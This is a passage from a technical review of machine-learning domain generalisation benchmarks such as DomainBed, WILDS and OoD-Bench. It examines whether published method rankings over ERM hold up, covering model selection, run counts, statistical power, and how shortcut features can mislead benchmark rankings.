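| Tiny-ImageNet-C, TTT, worst environment | 19.7 | 27.6 |

On CIFAR-10-C, the benefit of adaptation fell from 9.6 points to 0.5. On FEMNIST, ARM-BN and ARM-CML swapped places in the ranking. Zhang and colleagues attribute the changes to rewritten code, more tuning for all methods, and efforts to make their computers and software versions consistent. The experiment descriptions also show that CIFAR-10-C went from a ResNet-50 to a much smaller network, the batches of corrupted images grew from 50 to 100, and FEMNIST training switched from Adam to stochastic gradient descent. The standard errors, mostly below two points, did not indicate that scores could move this far.

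### ICRM on Camelyon17

ICRM's 92.0% on Camelyon17 without context is the paper's most striking result and the hardest to interpret. In that setting ICRM receives only a single patch, as ERM does, yet it scores 23 points higher.

Gupta and colleagues suspected that the transformer might be responsible, so they trained ICRM's full architecture as an ordinary classifier and called it ERM+. It scored 50.1%, with a standard error of 0.1 points, which is no better than guessing. ICRM scored 42 points higher with the same architecture and input.

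Their explanation is that context during training leads to better features, which the model keeps when the context is gone. They illustrate it with a linear example in which

$$y=\alpha x_1+\beta\mu_e+\varepsilon,$$

where $\mu_e$ is the average of a second feature, $x_2$, in environment $e$, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. ERM cannot see $\mu_e$ and uses $x_2$ as a substitute. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are correlated, this also distorts its estimate of $\alpha$. A model that sees $\mu_e$ in training learns the correct $\alpha$ and keeps it at test time, even with no context.

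ICRM's advantage over ERM on Camelyon17 and Tiny-ImageNet-C does not seem to come from information about the environment, although using context to infer the environment is a sound idea. With mixed training on Camelyon17, the context contains no information about which hospital a patch came from, yet ICRM scores 92.9% without context, no worse than before. The same is true on Tiny-ImageNet-C, where it scores 38.4% against 38.3% before.

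A failure of the baselines is at least as likely. ERM+ is not the only one near 50%:

| Method | Camelyon17 accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM+ | 50.1 |
| IB-ERM | 51.8 |
| Fish | 53.9 |
| IB-IRM | 53.9 |
| ARM with ICRM's transformer, 100 images | 55.0 |
| ARM, 100 images | 59.7 |
| Mixup | 62.8 |
| ERM | 68.6 |

Koh and colleagues also got a low score at this hospital, 59.5% with CORAL. But a method can score 50% either because it learned to rely on the stain or because it never learned the task. Accuracy on the training hospitals would distinguish the two, but Gupta and colleagues report accuracy only on new environments. The architecture itself can learn, since ERM+ reaches 77.4% on FEMNIST and 57.0% on ImageNet-R.

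Chance also affects the comparison. Gupta and colleagues repeated each search for settings three times, while the WILDS leaderboard expects ten runs on Camelyon17. ERM's score of 68.6% has a standard error of 7.8 points. ICRM's lead is too large to be due to chance alone, but its size is very uncertain.

A fairer comparison is with methods that also see 100 test patches. Batch-normalisation adaptation then scores 89.9% and ICRM 90.8%, a difference of 0.9 points with a standard error of about

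$$\sqrt{0.3^2+0.8^2}\approx0.85.$$

So on Camelyon17 there is no clear evidence that ICRM uses the extra patches better than a method that only recomputes a few statistics. Reaching this level without any extra patches would set ICRM apart, but that result needs to be replicated.

A related study offers a possible reason why context adds nothing here. *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers on sequences of labelled examples to tell landbirds from waterbirds, using a dataset of images where the background usually matches the bird. The rule from image to label was the same in every training sequence, so the transformer could store it in its weights and ignore the examples. Accuracy on the worst group was about the same with 512 examples as with two. When the researchers shuffled the dimensions of the image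 representation differently for each sequence, no fixed rule worked, and the model began to use its context.

Camelyon17 resembles the first situation, because what counts as a tumour does not change between hospitals. FEMNIST is closer to the second, because the same shape can represent different characters depending on the writer. The parallel is loose, because ICRM's context has no labels. The study also did not test ICRM or any of the four benchmarks.

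### Choosing the settings

Model selection can matter as much as the method. Suppose researchers train $k$ versions of a model that are equally good on average, and test accuracy varies between versions with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\rho$ is the correlation between validation and test accuracy, and both follow bell curves, the version with the best validation score has an expected test accuracy of

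$$\mu+\rho\,m_k\,\sigma,$$

where $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.16 for five.

On Camelyon17, ERM has a mean of 70.3% and a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Selecting the best of five runs on the test hospital itself means that $\rho=1$, and the reported accuracy would be about

$$70.3+1.16\times6.4\approx77.7\%.$$

The method would seem seven points better without having changed. Selecting on the test environment also favours unstable methods, because the gain from selection grows with $\sigma$. Held-out patches from the training hospitals avoid this bias but may not help much in choosing between runs, since networks can score almost perfectly on them and still perform very differently at a new hospital. Using a separate validation hospital falls somewhere between these two options.

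WILDS and DomainBed give opposite advice on which validation data to use. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that in-distribution validation data led to better out-of-distribution accuracy on DomainBed than holding out whole environments did. In an extreme case, DANN failed on Rotated MNIST when they held out each training angle in turn. Koh and colleagues found that a separate out-of-distribution validation set gave comparable or better results for the WILDS baselines.

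Koh and colleagues offer two explanations. WILDS datasets tend to have many more environments, and DomainBed's few environments can differ as much as cartoons and photographs do. This fits iWildCam, whose validation and test cameras are drawn at random from the same collection, so a model that does well on the first group should do well on the second. Accuracy on cartoons is a much poorer guide to accuracy on photographs. But the number of environments can't be the only reason, because Camelyon17 has just one validation hospital and selecting on it still helped.

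The other explanation is that the procedures differ. DomainBed has no spare environment for validation, so holding one out removes it from training, and the settings that work best with fewer environments may not be best for the full set. WILDS has separate validation environments, so the training data stay the same. Koh and colleagues did not test either explanation and call for further study.

The ARM and ICRM papers also select models differently. Zhang and colleagues chose the model with the best accuracy on the worst validation environment, while Gupta and colleagues chose the one with the highest validation accuracy, apparently the average. Selecting on the worst environment should raise worst-group scores, and on FEMNIST Zhang and colleagues got a higher worst-writer score from ERM, 62.4% against 59.0%. On Rotated MNIST their worst-group score for ERM was lower, 74.5% against 80.8%,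 so the selection rule is clearly not the only cause of the differences.

A search of five random trials can also miss good settings. This favors methods that work with almost any learning rate over those that need a particular value. Low scores for some baselines could therefore be due as much to the small search as to the methods themselves.

Some researchers still use test data for model selection. Harutyunyan and colleagues chose the learning rate of their transformer by its average test performance. The advantage is probably small, because they chose among only three values and averaged over five runs, but a reader who saw only the final accuracy could not tell that they had done this.

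## Do published rankings of methods hold up?

Published rankings mostly do not hold up. When researchers rerun competing methods with the same network, data and hyperparameter search, most of the published gains over ERM disappear. The bottom of a ranking is more reliable than the top, because some methods are clearly worse than ERM. A few gains on single datasets also recur across studies.

### Fourteen methods under one search

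DomainBed is the best-known rerun of this kind. Its final version compares ERM with 13 other methods on seven image datasets. Two of these are Rotated MNIST and Colored MNIST, where a digit's colour predicts its label in training but misleads in the test environment. The other five (VLCS, PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet) contain photographs and, in some cases, cartoons or drawings.

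For each method and test environment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random combinations of settings and trained networks with each. They repeated the study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, training 58,000 networks in all. Repeating the search shows how much the results depend on which settings were drawn, since a method can rank higher just because its random settings happened to be better. Error bars from repeated training with fixed settings don't include this variation.

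The table gives average accuracy when they selected models on held-out data from the training environments. The last column recalculates the average without DomainNet.

| Method | What it adds to ERM | All seven datasets | Without DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | Penalises differences between environments in the mean and covariance of the network's features | 67.5 | 71.8 |
| SagNet | Discourages reliance on the style of an image | 67.2 | 71.8 |
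| Mixup | Blends images from different environments | 66.7 | 71.4 |
| MLDG | Practises on simulated shifts between training environments | 66.7 | 71.0 |
| ERM | – | 66.6 | 70.9 |
| MTL | Gives the classifier a summary of the environment | 66.2 | 70.5 |
| ARM | Adapts to a batch of test images | 66.1 | 71.2 |
| DANN | Removes features that reveal the environment | 66.1 | 70.7 |
| RSC | Hides the features that the network relies on most | 66.1 | 70.6 |
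| VREx | Penalises differences in loss between environments | 65.6 | 71.0 |
| C-DANN | Applies DANN within each class | 65.6 | 70.2 |
| IRM | Looks for features that suit the same final classifier in every environment | 65.4 | 70.6 |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to environments with a high loss | 64.8 | 70.1 |
| MMD | Penalises differences between whole feature distributions | 63.3 | 70.0 |

CORAL leads ERM by 0.9 points, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no statistically significant improvement by any method. The errors they report for each dataset imply a standard error of about 0.32 points for CORAL's lead, which puts the lead right at the usual significance threshold for three repetitions. But CORAL is the best of 13 methods compared with ERM, and at least one of 13 could reach that threshold by chance up to about a quarter of the time.

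The study was also too small to show that the methods are equal. It had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the average only if it was about 1.2 points or more. The paper's statement that no method beats ERM by more than one point under any selection rule is not quite right. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz selected models by leaving out each training environment in turn, CORAL averaged 65.0% and ERM 63.2%.

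A near-tie is partly to be expected from this kind of search. Many of the methods add a penalty to ERM's loss, and the search can set the penalty's weight so low that the method behaves like ERM. A method tuned this way should rarely do much worse than ERM, even if its central idea is useless.

ERM also did well against results from earlier papers. On the four datasets with published results for comparison, ERM averaged 81.9%, while the best published result on each averaged 81.6%. A published method beat ERM only on PACS, where RSC had 87.8% and ERM had 85.5%. But when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran RSC, it scored 85.2%. Even when they selected models using the test environment, RSC scored 86.2%, compared with 86.7% for ERM.

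Much of ERM's strength comes from the network. On the five datasets other than the two MNIST ones, its average accuracy falls from 63.3% with a ResNet-50 to 58.0% with the smaller ResNet-18. CORAL's gain over ERM on the same five is 1.3 points. A paper that tests a new method on a large network, but copies its baseline from an older paper that used a smaller one, could therefore report a gain several times larger than the method's own contribution.

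### One dataset can decide the average

The average scores of the 14 methods span 4.2 points with DomainNet included, but only 1.8 points without it. DomainNet counts for only a seventh of the average, but the methods differ most on it, so it affects the ranking far more than that share suggests.

A method's ranking can depend heavily on one dataset, as MMD's did. In the first version of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's paper, from July 2020, MMD scored 39.4% on DomainNet and averaged 66.8%, almost level with ERM. In the final version it scored 23.4% on DomainNet, with a standard error of 9.5 points, so at least one of the three repetitions must have gone badly wrong. DomainNet accounts for 2.5 of the 3.2 points by which MMD now trails ERM. The other eight methods in the first version kept almost the same order in the final one, which suggests that rankings can be reproduced when the same people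 use much the same code.

An average can also hide gains and losses that cancel out, and these matter to anyone choosing a method for a particular problem. ARM is half a point below ERM on average, but it is 4.7 points ahead on Colored MNIST and 5.4 points behind on DomainNet.

CORAL's gain on Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects in different visual styles, is one of the few that appear repeatedly. It is between 2.0 and 2.8 points under all three selection rules in the final version of DomainBed, and between 1.1 and 1.5 points in the first version. This is decent evidence that CORAL helps on Office-Home, but not that it is the best method in general.

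### The WILDS baselines

Koh and colleagues tested CORAL, IRM and Group DRO on WILDS. They did not run CORAL or IRM on GlobalWheat because neither is easy to apply to object detection. The table uses each dataset's official metric, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 (1.3) | 23.9 (2.1) | 32.8 (0.1) | 15.1 (4.9) |
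| Camelyon17 | 70.3 (6.4) | 68.4 (7.3) | 59.5 (7.7) | 64.2 (8.1) |
| RxRx1 | 29.9 (0.4) | 23.0 (0.3) | 28.4 (0.3) | 8.2 (1.1) |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 (0.3) | 22.4 (0.6) | 17.9 (0.5) | 15.6 (0.3) |
| GlobalWheat | 51.2 (1.8) | 47.9 (2.0) | – | – |
| CivilComments | 56.0 (3.6) | 70.0 (2.0) | 65.6 (1.3) | 66.3 (2.1) |
| FMoW | 32.3 (1.3) | 30.8 (0.8) | 31.7 (1.2) | 30.0 (1.4) |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 (0.06) | 0.39 (0.06) | 0.44 (0.06) | 0.43 (0.07) |
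| Amazon | 53.8 (0.8) | 53.3 (0.0) | 52.9 (0.8) | 52.4 (0.8) |
| Py150 | 67.9 (0.1) | 65.9 (0.1) | 65.9 (0.1) | 64.3 (0.2) |

Outside CivilComments, the three methods score below ERM in 24 of 25 comparisons. The exception is CORAL on iWildCam, but its 1.8-point lead, measured over three runs, is too uncertain to be strong evidence. Several of the shortfalls are far too large to be due to chance, such as IRM's on RxRx1 and CORAL's on OGB-MolPCBA.

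The comparison somewhat favours ERM because Koh and colleagues generally chose the learning rate and similar settings for ERM and reused them for the other methods, tuning only the penalty weights of CORAL and IRM. DomainBed tunes every setting separately for each method. Implementation details may also explain some of the cases where other methods did worse than ERM. On iWildCam, Koh and colleagues suspect that their estimate of IRM's penalty is biased when a camera has few images. On Camelyon17, their search chose the smallest penalty weights it tried for both CORAL and IRM, so results on the validation hospital did not favour stronger penalties.

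Most of the gain that all three methods show on CivilComments comes from sampling some kinds of comment more often. Koh and colleagues also trained models with this sampling alone, using no special method.

| Training | Groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 56.0 (3.6) |
| Equal sampling | Toxic, non-toxic | 69.2 (0.9) |
| Group DRO | Toxic, non-toxic | 69.1 (1.8) |
| Equal sampling | The same two, divided by whether the comment mentions Black identity | 66.2 (1.2) |
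| CORAL | As above | 65.6 (1.3) |
| IRM | As above | 66.3 (2.1) |
| Group DRO | As above | 70.0 (2.0) |

Sampling the rarer toxic comments as often as non-toxic ones accounts for 13.2 points of Group DRO's 14.0-point gain, and the remaining 0.8 is within the noise. The implementations of CORAL and IRM sample the four groups equally, and their penalties add no measurable improvement over that sampling alone.

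The evidence is stronger for Group DRO than for the other two methods. With four groups, it beats equal sampling by 3.8 points, more than three times the standard error, so adjusting the weights during training seems to help with that choice of groups. But balancing the two labels, a one-line change to the sampling, gives practically the same score and requires no information about identities. Comparing Group DRO only with ERM would not show that this simpler change achieves almost the same gain.

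### How many runs a ranking needs

On Camelyon17, ERM is 1.9 points ahead of Group DRO. Each score is an average over ten runs, so the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{6.4^2+7.3^2}{10}}\approx3.1\text{ points}.$$

The data are consistent with a true lead of eight points for ERM or four points for Group DRO, so they don't justify ranking either method above the other.

To find out how many runs would settle it, let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ the true difference between two methods. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

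$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs. With $\sigma=7$ and $\delta=2$, this is

$$n=\frac{2\times49\times7.84}{4}\approx192 .$$

At two GPU hours per run, that is 16 days of computing for each method. A large laboratory could do this, but papers do far less. WILDS uses between three and ten runs, depending on the dataset. DomainBed repeats its search three times, as does *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021), which compares methods on different kinds of shift. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) uses five runs. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) repeats its experiments twice, and also selects its models on the test environment. An error bar from two runs is almost worthless, because a 95% confidence interval then extends 12.7 standard errors in each direction, compared with about two with many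 runs.

With ten runs on Camelyon17, a true difference of two points between two methods would reach significance only about one time in ten. The worse method would come out ahead about one time in four, or more than one time in three with only three runs. With ten runs, the measured gap has to be at least six points to reach significance, which is three times the true difference. If researchers mainly published significant improvements on this dataset, the literature would therefore exaggerate them.

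CORAL's deficit of 10.8 points on Camelyon17 is probably real, since it is more than three times its standard error. On Amazon, where the standard deviation is about 0.8, three or four runs are enough to detect a difference of two points. Three runs per dataset are therefore adequate for some of WILDS, but far too few to detect a difference that small on Camelyon17.

Extra runs reduce the noise from training, but not a ranking's dependence on a single test hospital. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends testing each trained model in several environments, though for a different reason. It argues that even under DomainBed's rules, researchers' choice of which range of settings to search can leak information about a single test environment into the results.

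### Do rankings carry over to other kinds of shift?

Ye and colleagues suggest that methods look no better than ERM because researchers mix two kinds of shift. In a diversity shift, the test data have features absent from the training data, such as a new stain. In a correlation shift, the training and test data share the same features, but the features' relation to the label changes, as with the colours in Colored MNIST. Papers still use the distinction, and *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) calls it particularly useful.

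Let $p$ and $q$ be the training and test distributions, and let $z$ be the features that do not determine the label. Let $\mathcal S$ contain the values of $z$ that occur in only one of the two distributions, and $\mathcal T$ the values that occur in both but with a different relation to the label. Ye and colleagues define

$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)q(z)}\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz .$$

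$D_{\text{div}}$ and $D_{\text{cor}}$ both lie between 0 and 1. Suppose half of all digits are red and half are green, in both training and test. In training, 90% of red digits and 10% of green digits belong to the first of two classes, and in the test these shares swap. No colour is new, so $D_{\text{div}}=0$. For each colour the sum over the two classes is $0.8+0.8=1.6$, so $D_{\text{cor}}=0.8$.

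For real images, $z$ is unknown, so Ye and colleagues train a network to tell training images from test images and use the features it learns. They checked the procedure on Colored MNIST. As they strengthened the reversal of colours, the estimated correlation shift rose from 0 to 0.67 and the estimated diversity shift stayed at 0.

They then compared 16 methods, including ERM, on four datasets dominated by diversity shift (PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17) and three dominated by correlation shift (Colored MNIST, the face dataset CelebA and NICO, a set of animals and vehicles). On each dataset, a method gets +1 if it beats ERM by more than ERM's standard error, −1 if it trails by more than that, and 0 otherwise. No method beats ERM on both groups. RSC and MMD total +2 on the first group and −1 on the second, while VREx and Group DRO total −1 on the first and +1 on the second.

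The conclusion that no method wins everywhere is sound, but the evidence for a reversal is weak because very small differences can change a method's score. On PACS, ERM's standard error rounds to 0.0, so CORAL scores +1 for a lead of 0.1 points, although its own standard error is 0.6. A method exactly as good as ERM, and equally noisy, would score +1 or −1 on about half of all datasets. Over four datasets, it would total +2 or more about 14% of the time, so we would expect about two of 15 such methods to reach that total. Two methods did, which is consistent with chance.

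The scores better support the weaker claim that success on one kind of shift does not predict success on the other. Across the 15 methods other than ERM, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.1.

Colored MNIST also dominates the averages for correlation shift. IRM averages 73.0% over the three datasets and ERM 63.1%. IRM leads by 30.3 points on Colored MNIST, but trails by 1.8 on CelebA and leads by only 1.2 on NICO, where the errors are larger than the difference. The Colored MNIST result also depends on selecting models with data from the test environment. In DomainBed, IRM leads ERM on this dataset by 9.9 points with this selection and by 0.5 without it.

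### The same datasets, a different order

*OoD-Bench* and DomainBed share 13 methods and four datasets, and both use 20 random trials repeated three times. If rankings were stable, the two papers should largely agree. The table gives each method's average difference from ERM over PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, calculated from the two papers' results. It leaves out the fourth shared dataset, Colored MNIST, because *OoD-Bench* selected models on the test environment for that dataset but not for the other three.

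| Method | DomainBed | *OoD-Bench* |
|---|---|---|
| SagNet | +1.6 | −0.3 |
| CORAL | +1.5 | −1.2 |
| Mixup | +0.8 | −1.5 |
| MLDG | +0.4 | −11.5 |
| VREx | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| RSC | −0.3 | +0.6 |
| MTL | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| DANN | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| IRM | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| ARM | −0.9 | −1.3 |
| Group DRO | −1.5 | −2.3 |
| MMD | −1.7 | −1.2 |

The rank correlation between the two orders, with ERM included, is 0.12. MLDG's collapse in *OoD-Bench* looks more like a technical failure than a property of the method, but without MLDG the correlation is still only 0.30. *OoD-Bench* used a ResNet-18 instead of a ResNet-50, did not freeze the batch-normalisation layers, and changed the data augmentation and the validation split. These ordinary choices, which many readers would skip over, were enough to reorder the methods.

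Even the ERM baseline can differ widely between papers. On Camelyon17, Ye and colleagues report 94.7% for ERM with a network pretrained on ImageNet, while WILDS reports 70.3% with a network trained from random weights. Pretraining is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Gupta and colleagues also used a pretrained network and got 68.6%. Trainable batch-normalisation layers, different augmentation or a different split of the hospitals could all have contributed. An ERM result of 94.7% also leaves other methods little room to improve, and those Ye and colleagues tested range only from 91.2% to 95.5%.

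### Does anything beat ERM?

Wiles and colleagues say that progress over ERM is real, contrary to what Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found. They trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six datasets. Four of the datasets contain simple shapes, rendered objects or toys photographed under controlled conditions, and the other two are Camelyon17 and iWildCam. Wiles and colleagues varied one attribute of the images, such as colour or hospital, to create three kinds of shift: the attribute was correlated with the label in training, some of its values were rare in training, or some were absent.

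The best approach depends on the shift. When the attribute is correlated with the label, learned augmentation works best. It uses a generative network (CycleGAN) to redraw training images with a different value of the attribute. When some values of the attribute are rare in the training data, pretraining on ImageNet is best. When some are absent, pretraining and standard augmentation have the best typical ranks over the six datasets.

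But the overall ranking doesn't show that the best method depends on the dataset. Pretraining does best on the four simpler datasets, augmentation or DANN on Camelyon17, and other network architectures on iWildCam. The simpler datasets largely determine the typical rank because they are four of the six, so it is a poor guide to choosing a method for hospital slides like those in Camelyon17.

Small changes to a task also affect how well methods do. On one dataset of coloured shapes, every method generalises perfectly to new shapes when the label is the colour, but not to new colours when the label is the shape. Random colour changes are essential on two of the simple datasets and harmful on Camelyon17. Such changes can produce colours that no stained tissue has. Stain colour jitter, which gave Gao and colleagues a large gain, changes only the amounts of the two dyes, so the two results don't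 necessarily conflict.

Wiles and colleagues disagree with DomainBed mainly about what counts as ERM. They treat pretraining and augmentation as improvements on a plain baseline, whereas DomainBed's ERM already includes both on every dataset except the two MNIST ones. The two studies largely agree about specialised training objectives. Wiles and colleagues find that methods such as IRM, CORAL and DANN bring limited gains, rarely much larger than those from augmentation. The useful comparison for a new objective is therefore with ERM plus good pretraining and augmentation.

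More recent tests outside image classification give similar results. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compares training objectives for recognising what people are doing from their phones' motion sensors. No objective significantly beats ERM in either of its two test settings, and in one of them several are significantly worse. In that setting, ERM++ comes closest to beating plain ERM, with a statistically insignificant gain of 0.8 points and a better score in 52.9% of runs. The results also depend on the network architecture. ERM++ gains 2.3 points with one architecture and 2.0 with another, while the alternative objectives do worse than ERM mostly with a third.

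Some researchers no longer compare their methods with published scores. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) compares its method with an unmodified DomainBed ERM under the same protocol, and omits published scores of related methods because their networks, tasks and selection rules differ. The results table covers fewer methods as a result, but the comparison is more trustworthy.

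### Why ERM is hard to beat

One defence of the specialised methods is that average accuracy is the wrong test for some of them. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) compares a classifier that makes 30% errors in every environment with one that makes none in half of them and 50% in the other half. ERM picks the second because its average error is only 25%, but in its worst environments that classifier is no better than guessing on a two-class task. Group DRO is designed to find the first kind, so it could work as intended and still rank low in DomainBed. The argument is valid, but it doesn't explain the WILDS results. FMoW and Amazon both score models on environments where they do badly, and Group DRO does not beat ERM on either.

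Another defence is that most datasets in DomainBed have only three to five training environments, which is too few to learn from. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves doubt that domain generalisation is possible on some of them, and ask why a network trained on photographs should be able to classify cartoons. They also point out that the standard problem leaves out information often available in practice, such as where and when an image was taken. They limit their negative result to the settings they tested, since no experiment could show that a method never beats ERM.

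WILDS can be used to check part of this argument, because several of its datasets have hundreds or thousands of training environments. CORAL, IRM and Group DRO all score below ERM on Amazon, which has 1,252 training reviewers, and on Py150, which has 5,477 training repositories. On iWildCam, which has 243 training cameras, only CORAL scores above ERM, and only slightly. If a shortage of environments were the main obstacle, these three methods should do best on datasets like these.

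Yet iWildCam does contain information that a method can exploit, since Gao and colleagues gained about six points there by pasting animals onto different backgrounds. Their method uses cut-outs of the animals in addition to the camera labels that CORAL, IRM and Group DRO also receive. On this dataset at least, the general-purpose penalties seem to have fallen short because they don't include knowledge of what the environments mean.

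## Can a benchmark favour the wrong model?

Even a benchmark meant to test robustness to shortcuts can rank a model that relies on one above a model that avoids it. A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere, such as the colour of the stain a hospital uses on its tissue slides.

Suppose one model uses only a stable feature, which gives the right label 75% of the time in every environment. Another uses only a shortcut, which is right 90% of the time in training. If the shortcut is still right 80% of the time in the test environment, the shortcut model scores five points higher, even though its accuracy fell by ten points and the stable model's stayed the same. The stable model scores higher only if the shortcut's accuracy falls below 75%.

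In practice the stable model faces a stronger rival, because ordinary training uses both features. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and each feature is a number that averages $+\mu$ in one class and $-\mu$ in the other, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. A model that uses only this feature has accuracy $\Phi(\mu)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The accuracies of 75% and 90% correspond to $\mu_s=0.67$ for the stable feature and $\mu_c=1.28$ for the shortcut. If the noise in the two features is independent, the best model for the training data adds them with weights $\mu_s$ and $\mu_c$. When the shortcut's average changes from $\mu_c$ to $m$ in the test environment, this combined model has accuracy

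$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_s^2+\mu_c m}{\sqrt{\mu_s^2+\mu_c^2}}\right).$$

| Shortcut alone | Stable feature alone | Both features |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (as in training) | 75% | 92.6% |
| 80% | 75% | 85.5% |
| 70% | 75% | 78.2% |
| 50% (no information) | 75% | 62.3% |
| 10% (reversed) | 75% | 20.6% |

The combined model stays ahead of the stable model until the shortcut's own accuracy drops to about 66%. At 70%, the shortcut is less reliable than the stable feature but still adds useful information. A correlation shift, as Ye and colleagues define it, therefore puts the stable model first only if the shift is large.

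### Accuracy on the line

Nobody has a full list of the shortcuts in real images, so researchers look for indirect signs of them. One sign would be that models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse out of distribution. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked at more than 3,000 trained models and found that those with higher in-distribution accuracy mostly did better out of distribution too. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers. The training datasets were CIFAR-10, ImageNet, FMoW, iWildCam and YCB-Objects, a set of computer-generated images for estimating an object's position.

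Like Taori and colleagues, they plotted each model's out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy. They rescaled both with the probit transform, $\Phi^{-1}$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and fitted a straight line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}})+b .$$

On a line with $a=1$ and $b=-0.5$, a model with 80% in-distribution accuracy would have about 63% on the shifted data, and a model with 95% would have about 87%. The second model's gap is smaller, at 8 points instead of 17, but both models are on the same line, so neither has any effective robustness.

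The line often fits very closely. It explains 99.6% of the variation between models on ImageNetV2 and 98.4% on FMoW, where Miller and colleagues used accuracy in the worst region. On iWildCam, models pretrained on ImageNet follow a different line from models trained from scratch. The line for pretrained models explains 88.1% of the variation between them, but the line for models trained from scratch explains only 53.6%, which is hardly "precise", the word Miller and colleagues use for these trends.

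Miller and colleagues also varied the training settings, the length of training and the amount of data. On CIFAR-10, models trained on anything from 1% to 80% of the images stayed on the same line, and such changes only moved them along it. One explanation from earlier theoretical work is that the shifts are mild and a more accurate model rarely misclassifies an image that a less accurate one gets right.

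Camelyon17 does not follow the pattern. Models with about 95% in-distribution accuracy had accuracies from roughly 50% to 95% at the test hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation, so random starting points explain only part of it. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Strong data augmentation greatly reduced the variation but did not eliminate it, as one would expect if models differ in how much they rely on staining.

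Miller and colleagues suggest that similarity between patches from the same slide or hospital may also contribute. The test hospital's patches come from only ten slides. If a network handles one slide's colour badly, it can misclassify thousands of patches together, so the score varies as much as it would on a far smaller test set. iWildCam has 48 test cameras, and FMoW's images come from many places, so doing badly on any one camera or place probably affects the score less. None of these explanations is established.

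### When a test can expose a shortcut

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the shifts in most benchmarks leave shortcuts useful, so the benchmarks cannot show whether a method has removed them. They call such benchmarks misspecified. On their view, accuracy on the line, the pattern in which better in-distribution accuracy reliably brings better accuracy elsewhere, is not evidence that shortcuts do little harm.

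Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example of this problem. Researchers trained a model to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays, but it learned to rely on chest tubes, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. If most patients with a collapsed lung at a second hospital also have a tube, the model will do well there too. Only a test with enough untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis, would reveal the fault.

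Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on shortcuts. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), a precursor to that paper, describes one such condition. The shortcut's relation to the label must reverse in the test data, or its signal must become weak enough compared with its noise.

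Either change can make the stable model more accurate than the combined model in the two-feature example. Reversing the shortcut lowers the combined model's accuracy to 20.6%. The stable model also leads without a reversal if $m$ falls from 1.28 to below 0.41, or if the shortcut's average stays at 1.28 but the standard deviation of its noise rises from 1 to more than about 2.4. The extra noise lowers the combined model's accuracy because the model still gives the shortcut the weight that suited the training data.

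If a test ranks the stable model first in this way, the two models cannot both lie close to a rising line. Suppose that a line with $a>0$ fits every model $f$ to within $\varepsilon$:

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}(f))-a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}}(f))-b\right|\le\varepsilon .$$

Let $c$ be a model that uses the shortcut and $s$ the stable model. In training, $c$ is ahead by

$$\delta=\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}(c))-\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}(s))>0 .$$

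If $s$ is ahead in the test, then $a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}})$ is smaller for $c$ than for $s$, so the two models' expressions differ by more than $\delta$. They can differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ if both models are within $\varepsilon$ of the line, so $\varepsilon>\delta/2$. For training accuracies of 90% and 75%, $\delta$ is 0.61, so at least one model must be more than 0.3 from the line. That is a large distance, about the difference between accuracies of 75% and 84%.

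A close fit therefore rules out a large change in ranking only among the models it covers. If every model in a study relies on the shortcut to a similar degree, they may all fall on a line even though a stable model that nobody has trained would beat them.

A missing line also does not prove that a benchmark is a good test of shortcuts. If a shift is so severe that every model is guessing, there is no line, but there is no useful ranking either. Wrong labels can have a similar effect. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows, using Colored MNIST and a modified version of FMoW, that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative.

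### Which datasets pass

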